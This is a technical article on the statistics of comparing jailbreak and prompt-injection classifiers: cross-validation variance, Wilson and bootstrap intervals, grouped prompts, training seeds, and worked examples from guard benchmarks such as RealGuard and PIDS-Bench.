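Nadeau and Bengio tested their correction on the Letter Recognition dataset. They drew 300 of its 20,000 examples at random, compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on 15 splits, and repeated this for 500 draws. A test at the 10% level should reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. They call the error rate of the uncorrected test on random splits "ridiculously high". The corrected test's error rate stayed close to 10% or slightly below in most of their simulations, and using more than 15 splits barely improved its power to detect real differences.

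For the 80/20 case, the derivation implies that an uncorrected test at the 5% level on 30 runs would find a "significant" difference between two equally good methods about 49% of the time, if the approximation held exactly and the scores were normally distributed.

Large gaps are still clear after the correction. If each run used 20% of the data for testing, fine-tuned BERT's 2.6-point lead over the runner-up in Hawkins and colleagues' 30 runs is at least 2.9 corrected standard errors, whatever the correlation between their scores.

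The correction is too large when the true correlation is below the assumed one, and too small when it is above. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) compare 13 ways of building such intervals. They call the correction factor heuristic and list no theoretical guarantee for it. The reasoning behind the factor applies to averages over prompts, such as TPR, FPR and accuracy, so using it for F1 or AUROC is a further approximation, though probably still much better than dividing by √J.

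### No unbiased variance for k-fold cross-validation

The fold scores from one pass of k-fold cross-validation are also correlated, because the training sets overlap and each fold's prompts help train the classifiers tested on the other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that any formula for estimating the variance from the errors of one pass will be too high or too low on average for some data distributions.

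The argument is short. Take n prompts in folds of m, and record an error of 1 or 0 for each prompt. The variance of the average error depends on three quantities:

variance = σ²/n + ω·(m − 1)/n + γ·(n − m)/n

- σ² is the variance of the error on one prompt.
- ω is the covariance of the errors on two prompts in the same fold, which share a classifier.
- γ is the covariance of the errors on two prompts in different folds.

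Covariance measures how much two errors tend to rise and fall together. The naive calculation sets the covariances ω and γ to zero, which can be a serious mistake even when they are tiny. When the 15,140 prompts of the Do Anything Now collection are split into five folds, σ² has a weight of 0.00007, ω has a weight of 0.2 and γ has a weight of 0.8. If γ were one ten-thousandth of σ², it would contribute more to the variance than the σ² term.

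Bengio and Grandvalet first show that we can estimate σ², ω and γ only by multiplying the observed errors together and averaging the products. These averages give σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the true average error, which is also unknown. A correct formula has to weight the three averages by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, and it also has to cancel μ². Since μ² cancels only if the weights add up to zero, and these add up to one, no correct formula exists.

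One dataset gives one average error. If the dataset happens to be hard and raises all the errors, the result looks the same as it would if the method had a higher true error. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help distinguish the two, because every repetition uses the same dataset.

Bengio and Grandvalet also measured the three terms in simulations with linear regression. With well-behaved data and large samples, σ² accounted for most of the variance because every training set produced nearly the same model. When they added outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with hundreds of examples. A fine-tuned classifier with thousands of varied prompts may be closer to the first case. A few very common templates could plausibly act like outliers, since the classifier would depend on which of them were in the training folds.

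The theorem still allows useful estimators that are slightly biased or make assumptions about the data. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) shows that an unbiased variance estimator exists for the average over all possible splits if the dataset has at least twice as many examples as each training set, plus two. For the Do Anything Now collection, that means training on at most 7,569 prompts instead of the usual 12,112. The result also requires a training method with no randomness, which excludes most fine-tuning.

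### Better intervals for cross-validation

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, tested naive intervals on simulated datasets with 90 cases and 1,000 features, using a logistic regression that kept only the most useful features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was 2.65 times too small, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. This is a hard case with very little data, and the problem may be milder for jailbreak datasets with thousands of prompts.

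Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it estimates uncertainty instead of tuning settings:

1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the rest, which gives an estimated error.
2. Train on all the rest, test on the fold set aside, and square the difference between its average error and the estimate.
3. Subtract the part of that squared difference that comes from the limited size of the fold.
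4. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

The average estimates how far a cross-validation result typically is from the true error, and it gave intervals with close to the right coverage in many of the paper's examples. Those examples used ten folds and 200 random divisions, which takes 20,000 training runs. A developer could do that with a linear probe on stored activations, but not with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter guard.

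Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the actual data.

Even a good interval of this kind leaves out randomness in the training procedure, such as random starting parameters. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues divide the uncertainty into a part from the finite test set and a part from the choice of training data, and they note that the theory behind the existing methods ignores randomness in training.

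### Which sources of variation matter most

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variance separately in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five tasks: two with images, two with text and a fine-tuned BERT model, and one in biology. For each source within training, they did 200 runs that changed only that source. They also repeated automated searches for training settings to see how much the result depends on chance in the search.

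Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random starting parameters and the order of the training examples each generally caused less than half as much. Hyperparameter search added about as much variance as the starting parameters. Many papers vary only the training seed, so their "±" reflects one of the smaller sources of variance.

Freezing the other sources of variation also makes the mean less accurate, which is easy to miss because the standard deviation gets smaller. If every run uses the same split and that split happens to raise the score, the average will be too high as well. Bouthillier and colleagues describe this effect with the formula for correlated runs given above. On the task where averaging helped most, the mean of many runs that differed only in their starting parameters was about as accurate as the mean of two runs in which everything varied, including the search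 for settings.

Varying everything except that search did much better. The average was as accurate as the average of 2 to 100 fully independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours with the search repeated each time. A developer with enough computing time for only ten runs should therefore change the split, the starting parameters and the order for each run.

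Fine-tuned guards have another source of variation that stays fixed across runs, the pretrained model they start from. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied its effect on language models that answer prompts, not on classifiers. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then ran safety training on each model separately with two seeds, which gave 150 models with a billion parameters each. The safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

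The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, and the pretraining run explained 32%. The seed for the safety training explained the remaining 19%, with an interval of 11% to 37%. The seed had even less effect on which prompts the models failed to refuse. Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data.

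If guards behave similarly, which nobody seems to have tested, guards fine-tuned from one starting model with different seeds would mostly miss the same attacks, and their results would show only a small part of the variation. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. The resulting models matched the original barely better than models with a different seed did. Tiny numerical differences between computers can grow over a long training run, so publishing a seed doesn't guarantee that someone else will get the same model.

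### Three seeds against a fixed score

Significance tests across seeds are still unusual in papers about guards, and *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Liu, Li and colleagues take GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and train it to reason in internal states instead of text, which makes it 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast. They also report a higher mean F1 over the three tasks of detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals.

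RealGuard was trained with three seeds at each of three sizes, and its mean F1 at each size was tested against GuardReasoner's published score. At 8 billion parameters, RealGuard scored 84.91 ± 0.12 and GuardReasoner scored 83.95. The standard deviation across the three runs is 0.12, so the standard error of the mean is 0.12 / √3 = 0.07 points. RealGuard's gain of 0.96 points is about 14 times the standard error. After a correction for testing three sizes, all three p-values are 0.012.

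The calculation is right, and Liu and colleagues state its assumptions that the three scores are independent and normally distributed and that the GuardReasoner score is fixed. All three runs start from the same GuardReasoner model and use the same training data and the same evaluation sets, which contain 13,474 examples in total. RealGuard also produces its labels with greedy decoding. The intervals therefore reflect almost only the variation caused by the training seed.

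GuardReasoner's score came from one training run, and another run would have given a different number. Treating the score as fixed therefore makes the intervals too narrow for a comparison of training methods. If GuardReasoner varied as much from seed to seed as RealGuard does, the standard errors would double and the corrected p-values would rise from 0.012 to 0.048, so the gains would be barely significant at the 5% level.

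The choice of test examples matters more. This table compares the gain in mean F1 with two other gains from the same paper, all in points:

| Size | Mean F1 | 95% interval for mean F1 | F1 on harmful requests | F1 on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +1.21 | 0.80 to 1.62 | +1.70 | −2.79 |
| 3B | +1.76 | 1.28 to 2.25 | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| 8B | +0.96 | 0.67 to 1.25 | +1.84 | −1.04 |

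Judging requests is the task closest to detecting jailbreaks. At 3B, RealGuard's F1 on this task was 81.29 ± 0.90, a gain of 0.48 points, and the same test gives a p-value of 0.45 for that gain. Most of the gain in mean F1 at that size came from detecting refusals.

The last column covers 3,095 adversarial examples, 2,210 of them from WildJailbreak. RealGuard is behind GuardReasoner on these at two of the three sizes, although the intervals for its gain in mean F1 are well above zero at every size. Those intervals describe only what would happen with other seeds on the same mix of examples. ToxicChat supplies 41% of the examples for the request task and HarmBench only 3%. At 1B, RealGuard gained 4 points on ToxicChat and lost 11 on HarmBench, so a different mix could have turned its gain into a loss.

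Some of the paper's other conclusions depend on single runs. To test whether introducing the internal reasoning in stages helps, Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the stages, which scored 0.38 points lower at 3B. RealGuard's standard deviation at that size is 0.20, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.28 even if the stages made no difference. A gap of 0.38 could easily be chance. The gap at 8B was 1.05 points, which is much harder to explain by the seed.

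## Uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts

Evaluators can use a single run to estimate how much a finished classifier's TPR or FPR would vary with other test prompts. They need only the number of prompts in the relevant class (harmful for TPR, benign for FPR) and the number of errors in that class.

A small number of harmful prompts makes the TPR estimate imprecise. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts from traffic in which 1% are harmful. The sample will contain about ten harmful prompts, and if the classifier catches nine of them, its true TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The 990 benign prompts don't narrow this range, so it makes sense to collect extra harmful prompts and correct for the changed balance afterwards. For a TPR near 90%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 50 harmful prompts, 4 points with 200 and 2 points with 800.

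Measuring a low FPR is hard for a similar reason, because false alarms are rare even when benign prompts are plentiful. The standard error as a fraction of the FPR is about 1 / √(number of false alarms), which is 25% for B's 16 false alarms. Reducing it to 10% would take 100 false alarms, which means testing 12,500 benign prompts at B's rate, or 100,000 if the FPR is 0.1%.

### An interval for a single rate

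The textbook 95% interval for a rate r measured on n prompts is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). It relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If a classifier catches 48 of 50 harmful prompts, the interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%, and if it catches all 50, the interval has zero width.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, this works out as:

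interval = (r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For A's 184 catches out of 200, r is 0.92 and the formula gives (0.9296 ± 0.0388) / 1.0192, or 87.4% to 95.0%.

| Result | Rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches 184 of 200 | 92% | 88.2% to 95.8% | 87.4% to 95.0% |
| B catches 178 of 200 | 89% | 84.7% to 93.3% | 83.9% to 92.6% |
| Another classifier catches 48 of 50 | 96% | 90.6% to 101.4% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
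| A flags 30 of 2,000 benign prompts | 1.5% | 0.97% to 2.03% | 1.05% to 2.13% |
| B flags 16 of 2,000 benign prompts | 0.8% | 0.41% to 1.19% | 0.49% to 1.30% |
| Another classifier flags 2 of 2,000 | 0.1% | −0.04% to 0.24% | 0.03% to 0.36% |

A TPR of 96% on 50 prompts looks better than 92% on 200, but both confidence intervals have a lower bound of about 87%. Testing the difference between A and B requires the paired comparison, not a check of whether their intervals overlap.

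Uncertainty in a low FPR makes precision uncertain too. At a prevalence of 1%, B's estimated precision is 53%. Replacing B's FPR with the upper and lower ends of its Wilson interval gives 41% and 65%. Also using the ends of the TPR interval widens the range only to about 40% to 65%, so almost all the uncertainty in B's precision comes from having just 16 false alarms.

### No errors at all

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on n benign prompts. If its true FPR is f, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that still gives this result at least 5% of the time solves

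(1 − f)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small f the solution is close to 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. To support a claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700 prompts, and two raise it to about 6,300. (The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end, about 3.8/n, because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

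Testing exactly 3,000 prompts is risky, though. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms. With 20,000 prompts, the evaluator could allow up to 12 false alarms, and the same classifier would pass about 79% of the time.

The rule also applies to a perfect TPR. A classifier that catches all 40 harmful prompts in a test set could still miss about 7% of such prompts.

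### The bootstrap within each class

F1, AUROC and most other scores combine the two classes, so they don't have a formula as simple as Wilson's. Evaluators usually use a bootstrap, as in the paired comparisons, but on one classifier at a time:

1. Score every test prompt once and save the results.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 harmful ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
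3. Draw 2,000 from the 2,000 benign prompts in the same way.
4. Calculate the score on these 2,200 draws.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

B's F1 of 0.904 has an interval of about 0.87 to 0.93. The procedure takes seconds because it doesn't require retraining the classifier or rescoring any prompts.

Drawing within each class keeps the number of harmful prompts at 200, which is right if the evaluator chose that number. If the test set is a simple random sample of traffic, its share of harmful prompts is also uncertain, so drawing from all 2,200 prompts together is better because it lets that share vary.

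The bootstrap fails when a class is very small or a score is close to 100%. If a classifier catches all 40 harmful prompts, every redraw also has a TPR of 100%, so the interval has no width. If it catches 48 of 50, the bootstrap interval is 90% to 100%, which includes a perfect TPR even though the classifier missed two prompts.

In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals for yes/no scores contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 examples and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals contained it 96% of the time with 15 examples and 95% with 100. The bootstrap did better on data from real evaluations, where its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time with 100 examples.

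*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a simple fix for a single rate, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before redrawing. For a TPR, these are one caught prompt and one missed prompt. The fix brought coverage to at least 95% at every rate and sample size presented.

Scores that measure whether two classifiers miss the same prompts are especially unreliable when there are few prompts. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) studied one such score in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. The score is 0 if two classifiers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. For A and B, it is about 0.48 on the harmful prompts. If one classifier makes no errors in a bootstrap redraw, the score is 0 regardless of the other's errors. With few prompts and high accuracy, this happens often enough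 to pull the bootstrap results below the true value.

### The dispute over error bars

Published scores for language models often have no error bars, and researchers disagree about which kind to add. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. Miller recommends confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the score or the sampling is complicated.

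Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two classifiers at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × (share of prompts on which they disagree − gap²) / gap²

A and B disagree on 9% of the harmful prompts, and their TPRs differ by 3 points. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 780 harmful prompts, nearly four times as many as the test set has.

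In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that normal intervals are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. They simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that 95% normal intervals on 100 examples contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly, including for F1. They recommend Wilson intervals for single rates and Bayesian intervals for more complicated scores, and say both are as easy to use as normal intervals and no worse on large tests.

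The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, since Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for tests with thousands of examples. But for jailbreak classifiers, the normal interval can be a poor approximation even on a test that large. For example, two false alarms in 2,000 benign prompts give an interval that extends below zero. Bowyer and colleagues also drew their true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, whereas jailbreak classifiers have rates close to 0% or 100%, where the normal interval is least accurate. The Wilson interval is the better default for both the TPR and the FPR.

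A Bayesian interval for precision takes a few lines of code. The evaluator draws many TPRs from Beta(1 + caught, 1 + missed) and many FPRs from Beta(1 + false alarms, 1 + benign prompts let through), then applies the precision formula to each pair. For B at a prevalence of 1%, the middle 95% of the results run from about 41% to 64%, almost the same as before.

### Groups of related prompts

Like McNemar's test, all the intervals so far treat the prompts as independent, so they are too narrow when many prompts share a template. A standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect, estimates how many independent prompts the test set is worth:

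effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on two prompts from the same template. If 200 harmful prompts come from 20 templates, m is 10, and with ρ = 0.5 the 200 prompts give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a TPR of 92% then widens from 87–95% to 79–97%.

The bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole groups:

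1. Group the related prompts, as for grouped folds.
2. Within each class, draw as many groups as there are in the test set, with replacement.
3. Include every prompt from each group drawn, and include it twice if the group comes up twice.
4. Calculate the score, repeat thousands of times, and take the middle 95%.

If some groups contain both harmful and benign prompts, the evaluator should draw from all the groups at once and let the class sizes vary.

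On three public benchmarks, Miller found that accounting for groups made standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models play strategic games, intervals from a grouped bootstrap were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored the groups.

Groups can also contain smaller groups. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of computer-use agents in which each scenario had several task configurations and each configuration had several attempts. Resampling only the attempts gave intervals that contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling scenarios too raised it to 95%.

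A grouped bootstrap still needs enough groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with mathematics problems generated from templates. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score, points | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, drawing whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
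| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

When the test prompts come from only ten templates, a 95% confidence interval that ignores the templates misses the true value about half the time. A grouped bootstrap interval still contains the true value well under 95% of the time, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ from one another.

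Qiu estimates the correlation ρ from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ). On the tests with repeated templates, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. ρ was about 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository, so evaluators shouldn't use a value from a different kind of group. For jailbreaks, they could estimate ρ from earlier classifiers' results on a dataset with many templates.

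### Combining seeds and prompts

When researchers train a classifier with several seeds, they have to combine the uncertainty from the seeds with the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. An easy mistake is to pool the decisions from all the seeds. Five seeds and 200 harmful prompts produce 1,000 decisions, but there are still only 200 prompts. Treating the decisions as independent would shrink the interval for a TPR of 92% to 90–94%, less than half its proper width.

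There are three better options, and each one answers a different question.

| What the researcher redraws | What the interval describes |
|---|---|
| Prompts, keeping each prompt's results from all seeds together | how these trained classifiers would do on other prompts |
| Seeds | how newly trained classifiers would do on these prompts |
| Both | how newly trained classifiers would do on other prompts |

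*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a bootstrap that resamples 200 prompts, keeping together all the responses to each prompt from all the compared models. The paper notes that this leaves out variation between training seeds. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) resamples over seeds instead. For each seed, it trains two methods and records the difference in their scores on a fixed test set, then bootstraps these differences.

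To resample both prompts and seeds, a researcher makes a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each seed. In each round, they draw rows and columns independently, with replacement, and average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. When two methods are compared, both must use the same drawn rows, and they should also use the same drawn columns if the runs are paired by seed.

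Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *The MultiBERTs* and showed how much it can change a conclusion. They trained 25 copies of the BERT language model for each of two methods of reducing gender bias, then measured the bias on 60 occupations. Redrawing only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 for the difference between the methods, and redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053. Redrawing both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence of a difference, although redrawing only the seeds had made the evidence look strong.

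With three or five seeds, a bootstrap over seeds is unreliable. For five seeds, its interval is typically about a third narrower than a t-distribution interval. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) resamples both seeds and puzzles. It notes that so few seeds limit the precision, and reports the individual differences and the standard deviation between seeds alongside the intervals.

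### PIDS-Bench

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report both kinds of uncertainty for the same prompt injection detectors, and the two kinds lead to different conclusions about one of the results. They split 35,000 of the benchmark's 40,479 distinct prompts into training, validation and test sets, keeping all paraphrases of a prompt in the same set. Five other test sets cover disguised attacks, unfamiliar subjects, unusual formats, separate types of attack, and "hard benign" prompts that look like attacks.

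The hard benign set has 1,472 prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 from three public collections by filtering for topics such as security and system prompts, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. They checked the labels on a sample of 200 and reported an error rate of 0.5% (Wilson interval 0.1% to 2.8%) because two annotators disagreed on one prompt. But the first annotator had judged three of the 200 not clearly benign, which suggests an error rate of 1.5% (interval 0.5% to 4.3%). Label errors at this rate hardly matter for false positive rates above 30%, but they would matter a lot for a rate of 1%.

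They trained three detectors with five seeds each and tested four existing ones without retraining. The table shows the trained detectors' results at a threshold of 0.5, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets. Every seed gave the same word-frequency model.

| Detector | F1 on the test set | FPR, ordinary benign | FPR, public hard benign | FPR, written hard benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
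| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 (0.002) | 2.5% (0.5) | 46.1% (6.4) | 48.4% (7.9) |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 (0.001) | 1.2% (0.1) | 31.4% (5.3) | 48.1% (8.6) |

A detector with an F1 of 0.988 flagged nearly a third of the security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold for any detector or seed brought that rate down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. Two of the existing detectors flagged fewer of these prompts but also caught fewer attacks. ProtectAI's flagged 8.3% and caught 86% of the attacks in the main test set, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% and caught 37%.

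Shire and Kim also chose a threshold for each seed by maximising F1 on the validation set. For DeBERTa, the five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, which shows that F1 barely constrains the threshold. The spread had little effect on the results, because the detector gives most prompts a score close to 0 or 1. With one seed, only about 5% of the hard benign prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The mean FPR on the public hard benign prompts was 32.8% with the five chosen thresholds and 31.4% with a threshold of 0.5 for every seed.

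To reduce the false alarms, Shire and Kim added 419 benign prompts that resemble attacks to the training data and retrained both neural detectors with the same five seeds. They tested the change in FPR with a bootstrap over prompts and with a paired t-test on the five seeds:

| Detector | Hard benign prompts | FPR before | FPR after | Change, points | Bootstrap interval | p-value across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
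| DistilBERT | public | 46.1% | 39.0% | −7.1 | −8.4 to −5.8 | 0.13 |
| DistilBERT | written | 48.4% | 1.2% | −47.2 | −50.4 to −43.8 | 0.0003 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | public | 31.4% | 31.0% | −0.4 | −1.4 to +0.5 | 0.90 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | written | 48.1% | 0.1% | −48.0 | −51.5 to −44.5 | 0.0002 |

The extra training data almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts, which it resembles, and both methods support this result. The methods give conflicting results for DistilBERT on the public prompts. The bootstrap interval of −8.4 to −5.8 is far from zero, but a p-value of 0.13 means that such a change could easily arise by chance with five seeds.

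Both calculations can be right, because the bootstrap holds the ten trained DistilBERT models fixed and resamples the prompts, while the t-test holds the prompts fixed and treats the five pairs of models as a sample of possible training runs. The bootstrap interval implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the t-test's p-value implies a standard error across seeds of about 3.7 points. The t-test's 95% interval runs from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 3. Combining the two standard errors gives 3.8 points, so adding more test prompts would hardly reduce the uncertainty. If seeds vary this much, it would take about 13 pairs of training runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 7.1 points.

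A developer deciding whether to add similar prompts to their own training data needs to know whether doing so reduces false alarms across seeds, because they will train a new model. Shire and Kim agree and call the reduction suggestive. The bootstrap interval supports only the narrower claim that these five retrained models raise fewer false alarms, on average, than the five original ones on prompts like these.

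Shire and Kim also used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the five differences by size. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so the test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level. The p-value of 0.125 for DistilBERT implies that the FPR fell with four seeds and rose with the fifth, where the change was smallest.

The DeBERTa result on public prompts is also less certain than its bootstrap interval suggests. Shire and Kim conclude that the extra data had no effect, but a p-value of 0.90 for a change of 0.4 points implies a 95% interval across seeds of roughly −9 to +9 points. That range includes a drop as large as DistilBERT's, so five seeds are too few to show that the two detectors respond differently. For both detectors, the differences varied about as much with the same seed before and after retraining as they would have with unrelated seeds, probably because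 the added prompts changed the order of the training examples.

Neither method accounts for how results might differ on prompts from other sources, and nor do the intervals in Fomin's study. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes the same limit for its own bootstrap. DeBERTa's FPR was 37.0% on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% on those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% on those from Dolly. About three quarters of the public prompts came from LMSYS. An equal mix of the three sources would have given an FPR of 20%, well below the bootstrap interval of 28.8% to 34.2%.

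## Reporting a comparison from start to finish

A fair comparison depends mostly on decisions the evaluator makes before seeing any test results. The steps below put the methods from earlier sections in the order those decisions come up.

1. Write down whether the choice is between finished classifiers or between training methods. State the prevalences that the classifier might face, such as 1% and 0.1%, and the highest tolerable FPR.
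2. Group related prompts, decide what should be new in the test (templates, sources or dates), and split the data accordingly.
3. Balance the classes only in the training data, if at all. Keep every benign test prompt.
4. Set every classifier's threshold by the same rule, on prompts outside the test set. For example, *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) uses 20% of the data for thresholds and reports results on the other 80%.
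5. Fix the number of test prompts and runs, and list what changes from run to run.
6. Choose the scores. TPR and FPR come first, then precision at the prevalences from step 1.
7. Calculate intervals, using Wilson's formula for TPR and FPR and a bootstrap for other scores. Draw whole groups if prompts are related, and draw seeds as well as prompts if the question is about a training method.
8. Compare the classifiers prompt by prompt, and correct for the number of comparisons.

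The evaluator should save the first six decisions in a dated file before scoring the test set, and report any later change. Choosing the metric at the end leaves a lot of freedom to influence how the classifiers rank. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that switching the metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of the tabular datasets studied.

### Which design suits which case

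| Case | Design | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Small dataset, classifier needs training | Repeated stratified folds that keep groups together, tuning in an inner loop, pooled counts | Number of harmful prompts |
| Large dataset, classifier needs training | One large test set of new sources or later dates, five to ten training seeds | Variation between seeds and between sources |
| Released guards | One fixed evaluation subset, one pass, paired comparison | Number of test prompts, match with real traffic |
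| Costly guards | A random fixed subset with extra harmful prompts, reweighted to the target prevalence | Budget |

Confidence intervals are least reliable when they come from cross-validation. Roth calculated ordinary 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation, and they contained the AUROC measured on a separate half of the data only 55% of the time. In a second test, Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping splits raised coverage only to about 76%. The AUROC on the separate half has its own random error, so the intervals probably contain the true AUROC somewhat more often than this.

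Fewer guards are expensive to run than people might expect. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 guards and general-purpose models, reports a cost of $0.95 per 1,000 short prompt-response pairs for GPT-5.2. At that price, scoring all 2,200 prompts in the example of A and B would cost about $2. Subsampling makes more sense for long documents, or for the tens of thousands of benign prompts needed to measure a very low FPR.

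### Two reports on A and B

Here is a report that many readers would accept:

> We drew 30 balanced test sets, each with all 200 harmful prompts and 200 randomly chosen benign prompts. Classifier A had an F1 of 0.951 ± 0.004 and classifier B 0.938 ± 0.003 (mean and standard deviation over draws). A scored higher in all 30 draws, so its advantage is consistent.

Every number in it is right. A second report uses the same classifiers and prompts:

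> We compared two finished classifiers on 200 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, with no shared templates. We set each threshold for a 1% FPR on 1,000 other benign prompts. Brackets give 95% intervals.
>
> | | A | B | A minus B, paired |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Harmful prompts caught | 184 of 200 | 178 of 200 | 12 by A only, 6 by B only |
> | TPR | 92.0% (87.4 to 95.0) | 89.0% (83.9 to 92.6) | 3.0 points (−1.1 to 7.1), p = 0.24 |
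> | Benign prompts flagged | 30 of 2,000 | 16 of 2,000 | 18 by A only, 4 by B only |
> | FPR | 1.5% (1.05 to 2.13) | 0.8% (0.49 to 1.30) | 0.7 points (0.2 to 1.2), p = 0.004 |
> | Precision if 1% are harmful | 38% (30 to 47) | 53% (41 to 65) | |
> | Precision if 0.1% are harmful | 6% (4 to 8) | 10% (6 to 15) | |
>
> B raises fewer false alarms on prompts like these. We can't tell which classifier catches more attacks.

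The first report's conclusion that A is better holds only for a balanced mix, since B has the higher F1 on the full test set.

The claim of consistency also fails, because only the benign prompts change between draws, so A's six extra catches count in every draw. A t-test that treated the draws as independent would put A's lead about 20 standard errors above zero. A paired interval that accounts for sampling new harmful and benign prompts runs from −0.010 to 0.036, so A's lead of 0.013 could be chance even on a balanced mix.

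The first report shows only that A had a higher balanced F1 on these prompts. It omits the clearest difference between the classifiers, which is that the odds that a flag is correct are 1.8 times as high for B as for A at every prevalence (approximate 95% interval 1.2 to 2.8).

### How accurate numbers can mislead

Researchers can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish, even if every result is real. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for imbalanced data, covers 69 studies that propose a method, and 68 of them report their own method as the best. The only exception was also the only study that registered its protocol in advance. One study can't show that registration made the difference, but when nearly every study favors its own method, readers can learn little from those results about which methods work.

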